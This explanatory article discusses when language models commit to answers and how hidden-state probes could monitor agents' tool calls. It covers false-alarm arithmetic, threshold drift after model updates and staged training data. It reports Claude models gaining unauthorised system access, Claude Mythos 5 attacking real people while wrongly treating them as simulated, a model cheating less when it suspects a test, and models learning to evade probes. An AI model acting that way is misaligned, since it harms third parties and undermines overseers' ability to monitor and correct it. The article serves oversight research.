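In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment of change in individual chains of thought. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced the model to answer and recorded its confidence in that answer. They placed the commitment boundary at the sentence that raised this confidence the most.

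In GPT-OSS-20B's answers to competition mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually raised confidence far more than any other. The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. After the boundary, the model often still expressed doubt and rechecked its work, but its confidence in the answer stayed high.

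Before the boundary, the models sometimes assigned fairly high confidence (0.69 on average) to a different answer that they later dropped. In the mathematics problems, chains of thought with at least one such interim answer were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens versus 306).

To check that the later text mattered less, the researchers altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to harder problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of cases when the changes came before the boundary and 95% when they came after. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

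The comparison is biased toward the researchers' conclusion. When they altered the second part, the model could still use the intact first part, but when they altered the first, it had no second part to correct the change. Text after the boundary usually doesn't change the answer, but when the researchers altered half of the later numbers, more than a quarter of the answers changed.

Each chain of thought could have a sharp boundary even though Boppana and colleagues found a gradual rise on hard questions. If ten answers each jump from uncertain to certain at a different point, their average climbs steadily and can look like one slow decision. Averaging had a similar effect on the readiness potential, where it made random drift look like steady preparation.

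The two studies disagree about what determines when the choice is fixed. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. This may be partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped every question the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which excluded most of the easy cases where an answer is available from the start.

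Scalena and colleagues also trained attention probes to recognise the boundary while the model was writing. On types of problem absent from the training data, the probes fired too early in up to 21% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. They note that forcing an answer may push a model to settle on something it would otherwise have kept considering. They did not test agents or tool calls, where they say the boundary might look different or not exist.

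### Asking a second model what the first will say

Researchers can use a language model to answer plain-English questions about another model's hidden states, instead of training a probe for one particular choice. Jo (2026) tried this in *Committed Before Reasoning* with a simple puzzle in which the user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and the model has to advise walking or driving. Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to be there.

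Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo took hidden states from 16 "walk" runs and 6 "drive" runs, just before the model wrote its choice, and used the reader to predict that choice. The reader output "walk" for 10 of the 16 "walk" runs and 5 of the 6 "drive" runs, but for only 17% of hidden states from unrelated prompts.

Jo suggests that walking is the model's default, and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. The model's behaviour fits this, since nine of the ten "drive" answers came with thinking mode on. But the reader produced its output after that reasoning, immediately before the model wrote its recommendation. If it had detected the model's current choice, it should have output "drive" in the runs where the model was about to recommend driving. It may instead have detected the puzzle's bias towards walking, which was present in every run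 whatever the model finally chose.

The reader was also very sensitive to wording. Jo tested it on hidden states that included the written answer "walk", where it should have succeeded easily:

| Question to the reader | Correct |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

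A monitor using the first question would have found almost nothing, and its operator might have concluded that the model was undecided. The question that worked best named both possible answers, which an operator can't always do in advance. Jo calls the results preliminary because they rest on six "drive" runs, one puzzle and a baseline from unrelated prompts.

### Which choices settle early

Most of this evidence concerns answers, but an operator cares about actions. In one of Datta and colleagues' tasks, the model had to select one tool from a fixed set. In the vast majority of examples, it named the same tool before any reasoning and after every sentence of reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, its answer stayed the same throughout in only about half of the examples. Across all the tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 32% of cases and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last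 change.

An action that requires planning takes longer to settle. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a small grid, where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. The software drew tokens at random. At many points in the reasoning before each move, they forced the model to choose between left, right, up and down. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move never changed.

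Half of the decisions had settled by 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling. When the model announced its move in the text, its preference had nearly always settled already, a median of 523 tokens earlier. The preference strengthened in almost the same way when the researchers looked only at the text before the first mention of a move, so the model was not just repeating a move it had already mentioned. This makes it unlikely that the measurement only picked up the next word, as the emission gap showed some probes do.

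The preference gradually became more stable. The chance that it would change at the next reading fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth, so a few moves could still change close to the end. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced move followed the transplanted text. The written reasoning therefore strongly influenced the action in this task.

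When a model works through a calculation step by step, its answer can become fixed even later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counted an answer as stable only if the model also answered correctly at every later interruption. By that standard, answers became stable near the end of the reasoning. The model could often answer correctly from the prompt alone, but then gave wrong answers when interrupted partway through the calculation.

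The table puts these results side by side. The percentages are not directly comparable, because each study defines commitment in its own way.

| Kind of choice | Study | What counts as settled | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting one tool from a set | Datta and colleagues | The forced answer stops changing | Usually before any reasoning |
| Recalling a fact | Boppana and colleagues | A probe or forced answer matches the final answer | Often at the start |
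| Comparing two sums | Zhang and colleagues | δ reaches 2 with no later switch | About 15% of the way to the verdict |
| Deciding whether a sum is even | Zhang and colleagues | The same | About 60% of the way to the verdict |
| Moving through a grid | Okcu and colleagues | The preferred move stops changing | Typically about halfway |
| Mathematics, logic and science problems that need reasoning | Scalena and colleagues | The largest rise in confidence | 13% to 68% of the way, varying mainly by model |
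| Step-by-step calculation | *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | The forced answer stays correct | Near the end |

A model's choice tends to settle early when the prompt contains what the model needs and one option stands out, and late when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model has to write down first. By this pattern, the choice of tool should be among the easiest to read in advance when a request plainly matches one available tool. Steering can still change a settled choice, and Esakkiraja and colleagues used it to flip between 7% and 79% of tool choices.

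The pattern also suggests that early readings, even confident ones, are least reliable when one easily overlooked fact makes the obvious answer wrong, as in the Python question and the car-wash puzzle. A model may lean strongly towards the obvious answer at first and change only if it notices that fact.

No language model in the experiments receives new outside information partway through a decision, as it would from a folder listing in the backups example. A reading taken at the end of the prompt cannot reflect what a tool returns later, even if the choice already appears settled.

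## What a working monitor would need

A reading can go out of date when a tool returns its result, so a monitor for a deployed agent would have to read the hidden states again before every action. The software would then have to act on each reading, for example by letting the call run, sending it to someone for review or blocking it.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work at the bank Barclays, describe a similar design in *Beyond the Black Box*. They have in mind agents whose tool calls might place a trade or send a client instruction.

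### A design that can allow, review or block

Before each step, two probes read the agent's hidden states, averaged over the last 32 tokens. One estimates whether the step needs a tool, and the other estimates whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. The software would let a needed, low-risk call run. If the first probe indicated a tool was needed but the agent was about to answer without one, the software would pause for review. It would block a high-risk call, run it in a sandbox or wait for someone's approval.

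The table lists what such a monitor needs and how Tatsat and Shater provided it.

| Requirement | What Tatsat and Shater used |
|---|---|
| Access to hidden states | Two downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B |
| A defined set of actions | All tool calls, graded by risk |
| Labelled examples | Recorded agent runs, with the risk grades based on keywords |
| A threshold | Left unchanged when they tried the probes on new tools |
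| Lead time | A reading before the model writes anything in that step |
| A response | Allow, review, sandbox or block |

The first requirement rules out most companies that rent a model, since they normally receive only its output. Even a company that runs its own model needs software that can save the hidden states. The program vLLM can save them while a model is in use. However, *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documented method writes the states to shared storage and requires the operator to switch off a feature that processes long prompts in pieces.

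A monitor also needs a definition of the actions it should catch. Tatsat and Shater graded calls by their likely consequences. Looking something up is low risk, creating or changing something within limits is medium risk, and logging in, sending messages to outsiders and running dangerous commands are high risk. These grades describe kinds of action, so an email to a colleague and an email to a competitor might well get the same grade.

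The grades came from keyword lists, which an operator could also apply to a finished call while the software holds it. The probe's advantage is that it works before the call exists. The labels also came from the next action recorded in the dataset rather than from what the monitored model did next. The probe therefore learned which kind of action the situation called for, but an operator most wants to catch an agent that departs from the expected action.

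The table shows how well the risk probe did on tool calls it had not seen in training.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls tested | 987 | 1,004 |
| High-risk calls among them | 69 | 89 |
| High-risk calls flagged as high | 49 (71%) | 61 (69%) |
| Other calls wrongly flagged as high | 20 (2.2%) | 30 (3.3%) |
| Overall accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

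Most calls are low risk, so a program that always answered "low" would be almost as accurate overall as the probe. That comparison understates how useful the probe's alarms are. For GPT-OSS-20B, 49 of the 69 calls it flagged as high risk were high risk.

Tatsat and Shater converted the hidden states into features, similar to those in the rhyme experiments, before applying their probes. Probes applied directly to the hidden states were somewhat more accurate on the same test data, but the researchers kept the features because an auditor can see which ones set off an alarm. Several of the strongest features for high-risk calls concerned passwords and logging in. The researchers tested the probes' predictions, but not what happens when software pauses or blocks calls because of them.

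### One harmful action in 10,000

About 7% of the tool calls in the GPT-OSS-20B test were high risk. Harmful actions by a deployed agent should be much rarer, so a monitor with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of harmful actions with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a million actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
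- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 1% of them, or 9,999.
- The monitor raises 10,089 alarms, of which 90, or 0.9%, are real.

A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours, about a month of full-time work, and would check 112 alarms for each harmful action found. With so few real cases, a tired reviewer could easily start approving everything.

After an alarm, the chance that an action is harmful rises from 0.01% to 0.9%, about 89 times as high. That is a good reason to look more closely at the action, but not to block it.

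Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions at the same false-alarm rate, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless action in 11,000. Few studies of probes on language models have enough harmless examples to measure a rate that low.

The risk probe for GPT-OSS-20B would do worse than the imaginary monitor. If it kept its 71% detection rate and 2.2% false-alarm rate, then in a million actions it would catch 71 high-risk calls and raise about 21,800 false alarms, so only 0.3% of its alarms would be correct. On the test data, 71% of its alarms were correct, only because high-risk calls were much more common there.

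### Adding a second check

An operator can use the probe to choose which actions to send to a check that uses more compute, such as a second language model that reads the whole conversation. Suppose this check also detects 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, it flags 81 of the 90 harmful actions the probe caught and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones the probe flagged by mistake. About 45% of the actions flagged by both are then harmful, and the second check runs on only about 1% of all actions.

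The result depends heavily on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. If the probe flags a harmless command as dangerous, the second model may flag it too. The table compares some possibilities for a million actions.

| Design | Actions sent to the second check | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
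| Probe, then a check with unrelated mistakes | 10,089 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Probe, then a check that repeats 20% of its false alarms | 10,089 | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |
| More sensitive probe (99% detection, 5% false alarms), then a check with unrelated mistakes | 50,094 | 89 | 500 | 15% |

The second check can't catch harmful actions that the probe misses, so an operator may prefer the more sensitive probe in the last row. It catches eight more harmful actions than the second design, but the second check, which uses more resources, has to run five times as often.

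The operator can also set two thresholds, so that the software allows actions that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to the second check. The decoder that Maoz and colleagues built for matching pennies could skip rounds where its prediction was uncertain. But a monitor that abstains has to pass the decision to something else, because each action must be either allowed or blocked.

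Suppose that 40 of the 100 harmful actions and 10 of the 999,900 harmless ones score above the upper threshold. The software blocks these 50 at once. Another 50 harmful actions fall between the thresholds, and the second check catches 45 of them while wrongly flagging about 100 harmless ones. The system therefore catches 85 harmful actions with 110 false alarms, compared with 81 and 100 when every alarm goes to the second check. Immediate blocking stops four more harmful actions because the second check would have missed about one in ten of the 40, but it also blocks ten harmless actions that the second check would almost certainly have cleared.

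Serious cases can be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

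That is about one incident in 120 million transcripts, although many of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for one. If the second stage had wrongly flagged 1% of the transcripts it read, it would have produced about 92,000 false alarms. The search took place afterwards and used text instead of hidden states, but it shows why a first stage that uses little compute matters. Without it, Claude would have had to read 52 times as many transcripts.

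### Probes in use on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a similar combination for detecting users' requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Because attacks are rare, they chose the thresholds with a measure that weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

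They then used two thresholds and sent only the uncertain prompts to Flash. When 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. At another setting, it outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Long prompts caused the probes' most serious failure. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, which dilutes a short harmful request. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and 990 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is −0.94, so a probe with a threshold of 0 would not flag the prompt. A probe that averages each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average would score the prompt 5 and flag it.

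Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in prompts containing whole collections of code. Harmless prompts of the same type averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares several ways of combining the scores, including attention probes, which give some tokens more weight than others.

| How the probe combines its scores | Training prompts | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
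| Average over all tokens | Short | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Short | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest result from any ten-token window | Short | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest-scoring tokens | Short | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe | Short and long | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Looking only at the highest-scoring tokens creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Among 900,000 tokens, some harmless ones will score highly by chance, and the probe flagged almost half of the harmless prompts. The ten-token windows mostly avoid both problems. Including long prompts in the training data worked about as well, but training took 22 times as much compute.

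An agent's record also grows long as it reads files and web pages, so a monitor for agents could have the same dilution problem. A probe that reads only the last few tokens before each call avoids this problem, but it may miss information in the model's hidden states at earlier tokens.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests still missed 42% of the attacks when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised them as parts of a story, while Flash missed 21%.

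Google's use of probes on Gemini shows that a company can read hidden states in a widely used product. It doesn't show that the company can tell what Gemini is about to do, because Google uses the probes only to detect misuse by users. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's output for future work, and did not study whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a response.

### When the model changes

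A threshold that works on one version of a model may not work on the next. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds.

The researchers made 18 comparisons using 16 publicly available updates, two of which they also tested on a second set of prompts. In the first group of nine comparisons, the original was always a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In the second group, which mostly compared versions already trained to follow instructions, the rate at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. A company updating a finished product is closer to the second group.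 The groups also differed in the prompts and how the researchers presented them, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

The table shows the two most extreme cases.

| Update | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to instruction-following model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | About 1% to less than 0.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

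AUROC hardly changed in either case, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. If an update added 1 to every score, the ranking would stay the same, but many harmless prompts would exceed the old threshold. An operator who checked only the AUROC after each update would have missed both the many new false alarms and the loss of half the detections.

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the first update would raise the number of false alarms per million actions from about 10,000 to 151,000. It would also raise the number of harmful actions caught, but only from about 40 to 79.

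A fairly simple repair is for the operator to keep 1,000 harmless prompts, run them through the new model and set the threshold to flag the ten with the highest scores. This brought the false-alarm rate back to within a few percent of its target in all nine of the first group, without new harmful examples. The operator also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

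A thousand prompts are enough to set a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, but not one with the 0.009% rate at which half the alarms would be real. At that lower rate, even 100,000 harmless actions would produce only about nine false alarms.

New tools can have a similar effect to a new model. Tatsat and Shater built a probe that tests whether a step needs a tool. When they applied it without adjustment to a different set of tasks, it agreed with the answer key 88% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 78% for Gemma. They still concluded that the thresholds would need resetting, and the risk probe transferred less well.

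### Checking an agent at every step

In the same test, GPT-OSS-20B agents made their first mistake after 1.7 turns on average, and Gemma agents after 1.2. A monitor that needs several turns of evidence would often be too late, so a working monitor has to check from the beginning and keep checking. Each check adds to the risk of stopping an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-action tasks (1 − 0.99^50). Errors on the same task are often correlated, which would lower this figure, so an operator can't work out how often tasks will be interrupted from the per-action rate alone.

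Ruan and colleagues built a system that predicts whether an agent will fail its task and stops the attempt early to save computation. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the agent's latest action. If the probe's estimate of failure exceeds that round's threshold, the system ends the attempt. They tested three small models on two tasks, crafting items from recipes in a text game and shopping on a simulated website, with 800 attempts for each combination of model and task.

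Suppose two rounds each let through 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded. If both stop the same attempts, 98% get through, but if they stop different ones, only 96% do. With six rounds, as few as 88% could get through. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the six thresholds together, using separate data, so that a target share of the successful attempts would get through all six rounds.

The table gives the share of generated tokens saved. "One check" means the best system that could stop an attempt in only one of the rounds.

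| Task and model | One check, keeping 90% of successes | Six checks, keeping 90% | Six checks, keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| Crafting, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| Crafting, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| Shopping, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| Shopping, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| Shopping, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

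Keeping 90% of successes means throwing away one successful attempt in ten, which many operators would consider a large loss. Ruan and colleagues calculated the savings from recorded runs and did not measure savings in time or money.

Checking in several rounds helped most where the early signal was weak. For Qwen3-1.7B on the shopping task, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. A system that checks only once must either act early on a poor prediction or act late, when there is less left to save.

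Hidden states also predicted failure better than a summary of the agent's behaviour, which included the probability the model had assigned to its own tokens, how much it had written and how often the task had returned an error. When the system had to keep 95% of successes, probes on the hidden states saved 41.6% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on the shopping task, compared with 9.9% for the behavioural summary. For Qwen-2.5-7B on the crafting task, the figures were 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding the summary to the hidden states did not improve the results further.

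A summary of this kind is a weak text baseline because it leaves out almost everything the agent wrote. In Sinha's tests on planted instructions, hidden states outperformed a crude word counter but not a better one, so a weak baseline can make hidden states look more useful than they are. A second language model that read the whole transcript might have predicted failure as well as the probe did, though it would have needed much more compute.

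The system does nothing when it lacks the evidence to act safely. In a harder set of household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded so rarely that few successful attempts were available to set the thresholds, and the savings in computation fell to between 1% and 4%. Doing nothing is sensible when the aim is to save computation, but in a safety monitor it would let the harmful action through. The monitor would need to respond to uncertainty differently, such as by holding the call.

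Predicting failure is also easier than predicting harm. Agents fail often, so the researchers had many examples of both success and failure, and far more than one in 10,000 attempts were worth stopping.

### Where the labelled examples would come from

Ruan and colleagues give a formula for how many examples it takes to guarantee a result, and the same arithmetic applies to a monitor for harmful actions. If a monitor detects a share ρ of harmful actions, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is ρ^n. To be 95% confident that detection is at least ρ, even after a test with no misses, an operator needs enough examples to make ρ^n no more than 0.05:

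n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ

This gives 29 examples for 90% detection and 299 for 99%. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an operator would expect to check about three million actions to find 299 harmful ones. Checking only the actions that an existing monitor had flagged would take less work, but the examples would exclude every harmful action that monitor missed.

Researchers therefore stage harmful situations or generate examples. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, breaks down misbehaviour such as deception and self-preservation into 18 warning signs and trains a linear probe for each one on generated conversations. Across five kinds of misbehaviour, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on material unlike their training data, about the same as a strong language model acting as a judge. They also raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations.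 This suggests that probes trained on artificial examples can transfer to new ones, but the misbehaviour in the tests also came from benchmarks and situations designed to provoke it.

Staged examples may differ from real ones because models often suspect a test. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal state of Claude Mythos 5.2 as well as its text, and in 43% of its audit transcripts they connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Discussing these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

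An informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

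A model that behaves well when it classifies a situation as a likely test will provide few harmful examples for training a probe. If all the harmful examples come from staged situations and the harmless ones come from ordinary use, the probe can separate them by detecting that classification. Its AUROC could then be close to 1.0 even if it would miss a harmful action in real use. Similarly, a probe can recognise a planted instruction without predicting whether the agent will obey it. To avoid this problem, researchers would need harmless examples from the same staged situations.

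Staged and real cases may differ less than they seem to, because a model can also believe that a real situation is a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

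Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model seems to know that it is in one. Staged examples in which the model reasons that it is in a simulation may therefore resemble some real incidents quite closely. They are a poorer guide to how a model would behave if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

Training can also make a probe less reliable, because a model under pressure to avoid detection may learn to change the hidden states that the probe reads.

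### What an alarm can justify

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review. How accurate an alarm has to be depends on what it triggers. Holding an email for half a second causes almost no disruption, even if 99% of alarms are false. Blocking a payment causes more, and withdrawing a model from use could cost a company a large part of its income.

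Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that an alarm based only on a model's internal state is unlikely to be enough for the most drastic responses. Suppose a method for reading hidden states indicates that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is no accident, but nobody can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't persuade the relevant people to take strong measures, even if theory and experiments supported the method well. The essay makes the same point about a deception probe that gives suspiciously high scores when researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape.

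Base rates give decision-makers a better reason to doubt an alarm than unfamiliarity with the method does. If fewer than 1% of a monitor's alarms are real, a decision-maker is probably right not to withdraw a model after a single alarm.

According to Redwood Research's essay, such an alarm could still help investigators decide where to look for behaviour that people can understand, such as an input that makes the model do something plainly harmful. They have to be careful, because a determined enough search might make any model look bad. Internal evidence can also help to establish the intent behind an observed action, such as whether a model that damaged a piece of research did so on purpose.

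Some responses don't require everyone to be convinced. Employees who trust the method could tighten the restrictions on a model they suspect, and a company could commit in advance to a particular response if an alarm meets agreed conditions. The essay also suggests a binding contract between people who are more and less worried. A company that made an advance commitment would still need to state the false-alarm rate and measure it again after every update, or it might be bound to act on thousands of false alarms.

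In the backups example, a high probe score would be a poor reason to shut down the agent, but it could justify holding the deletion while someone checked the folder. If the folder contained the only copy of last year's accounts, the reviewer could show that to a manager who knew nothing about hidden states.
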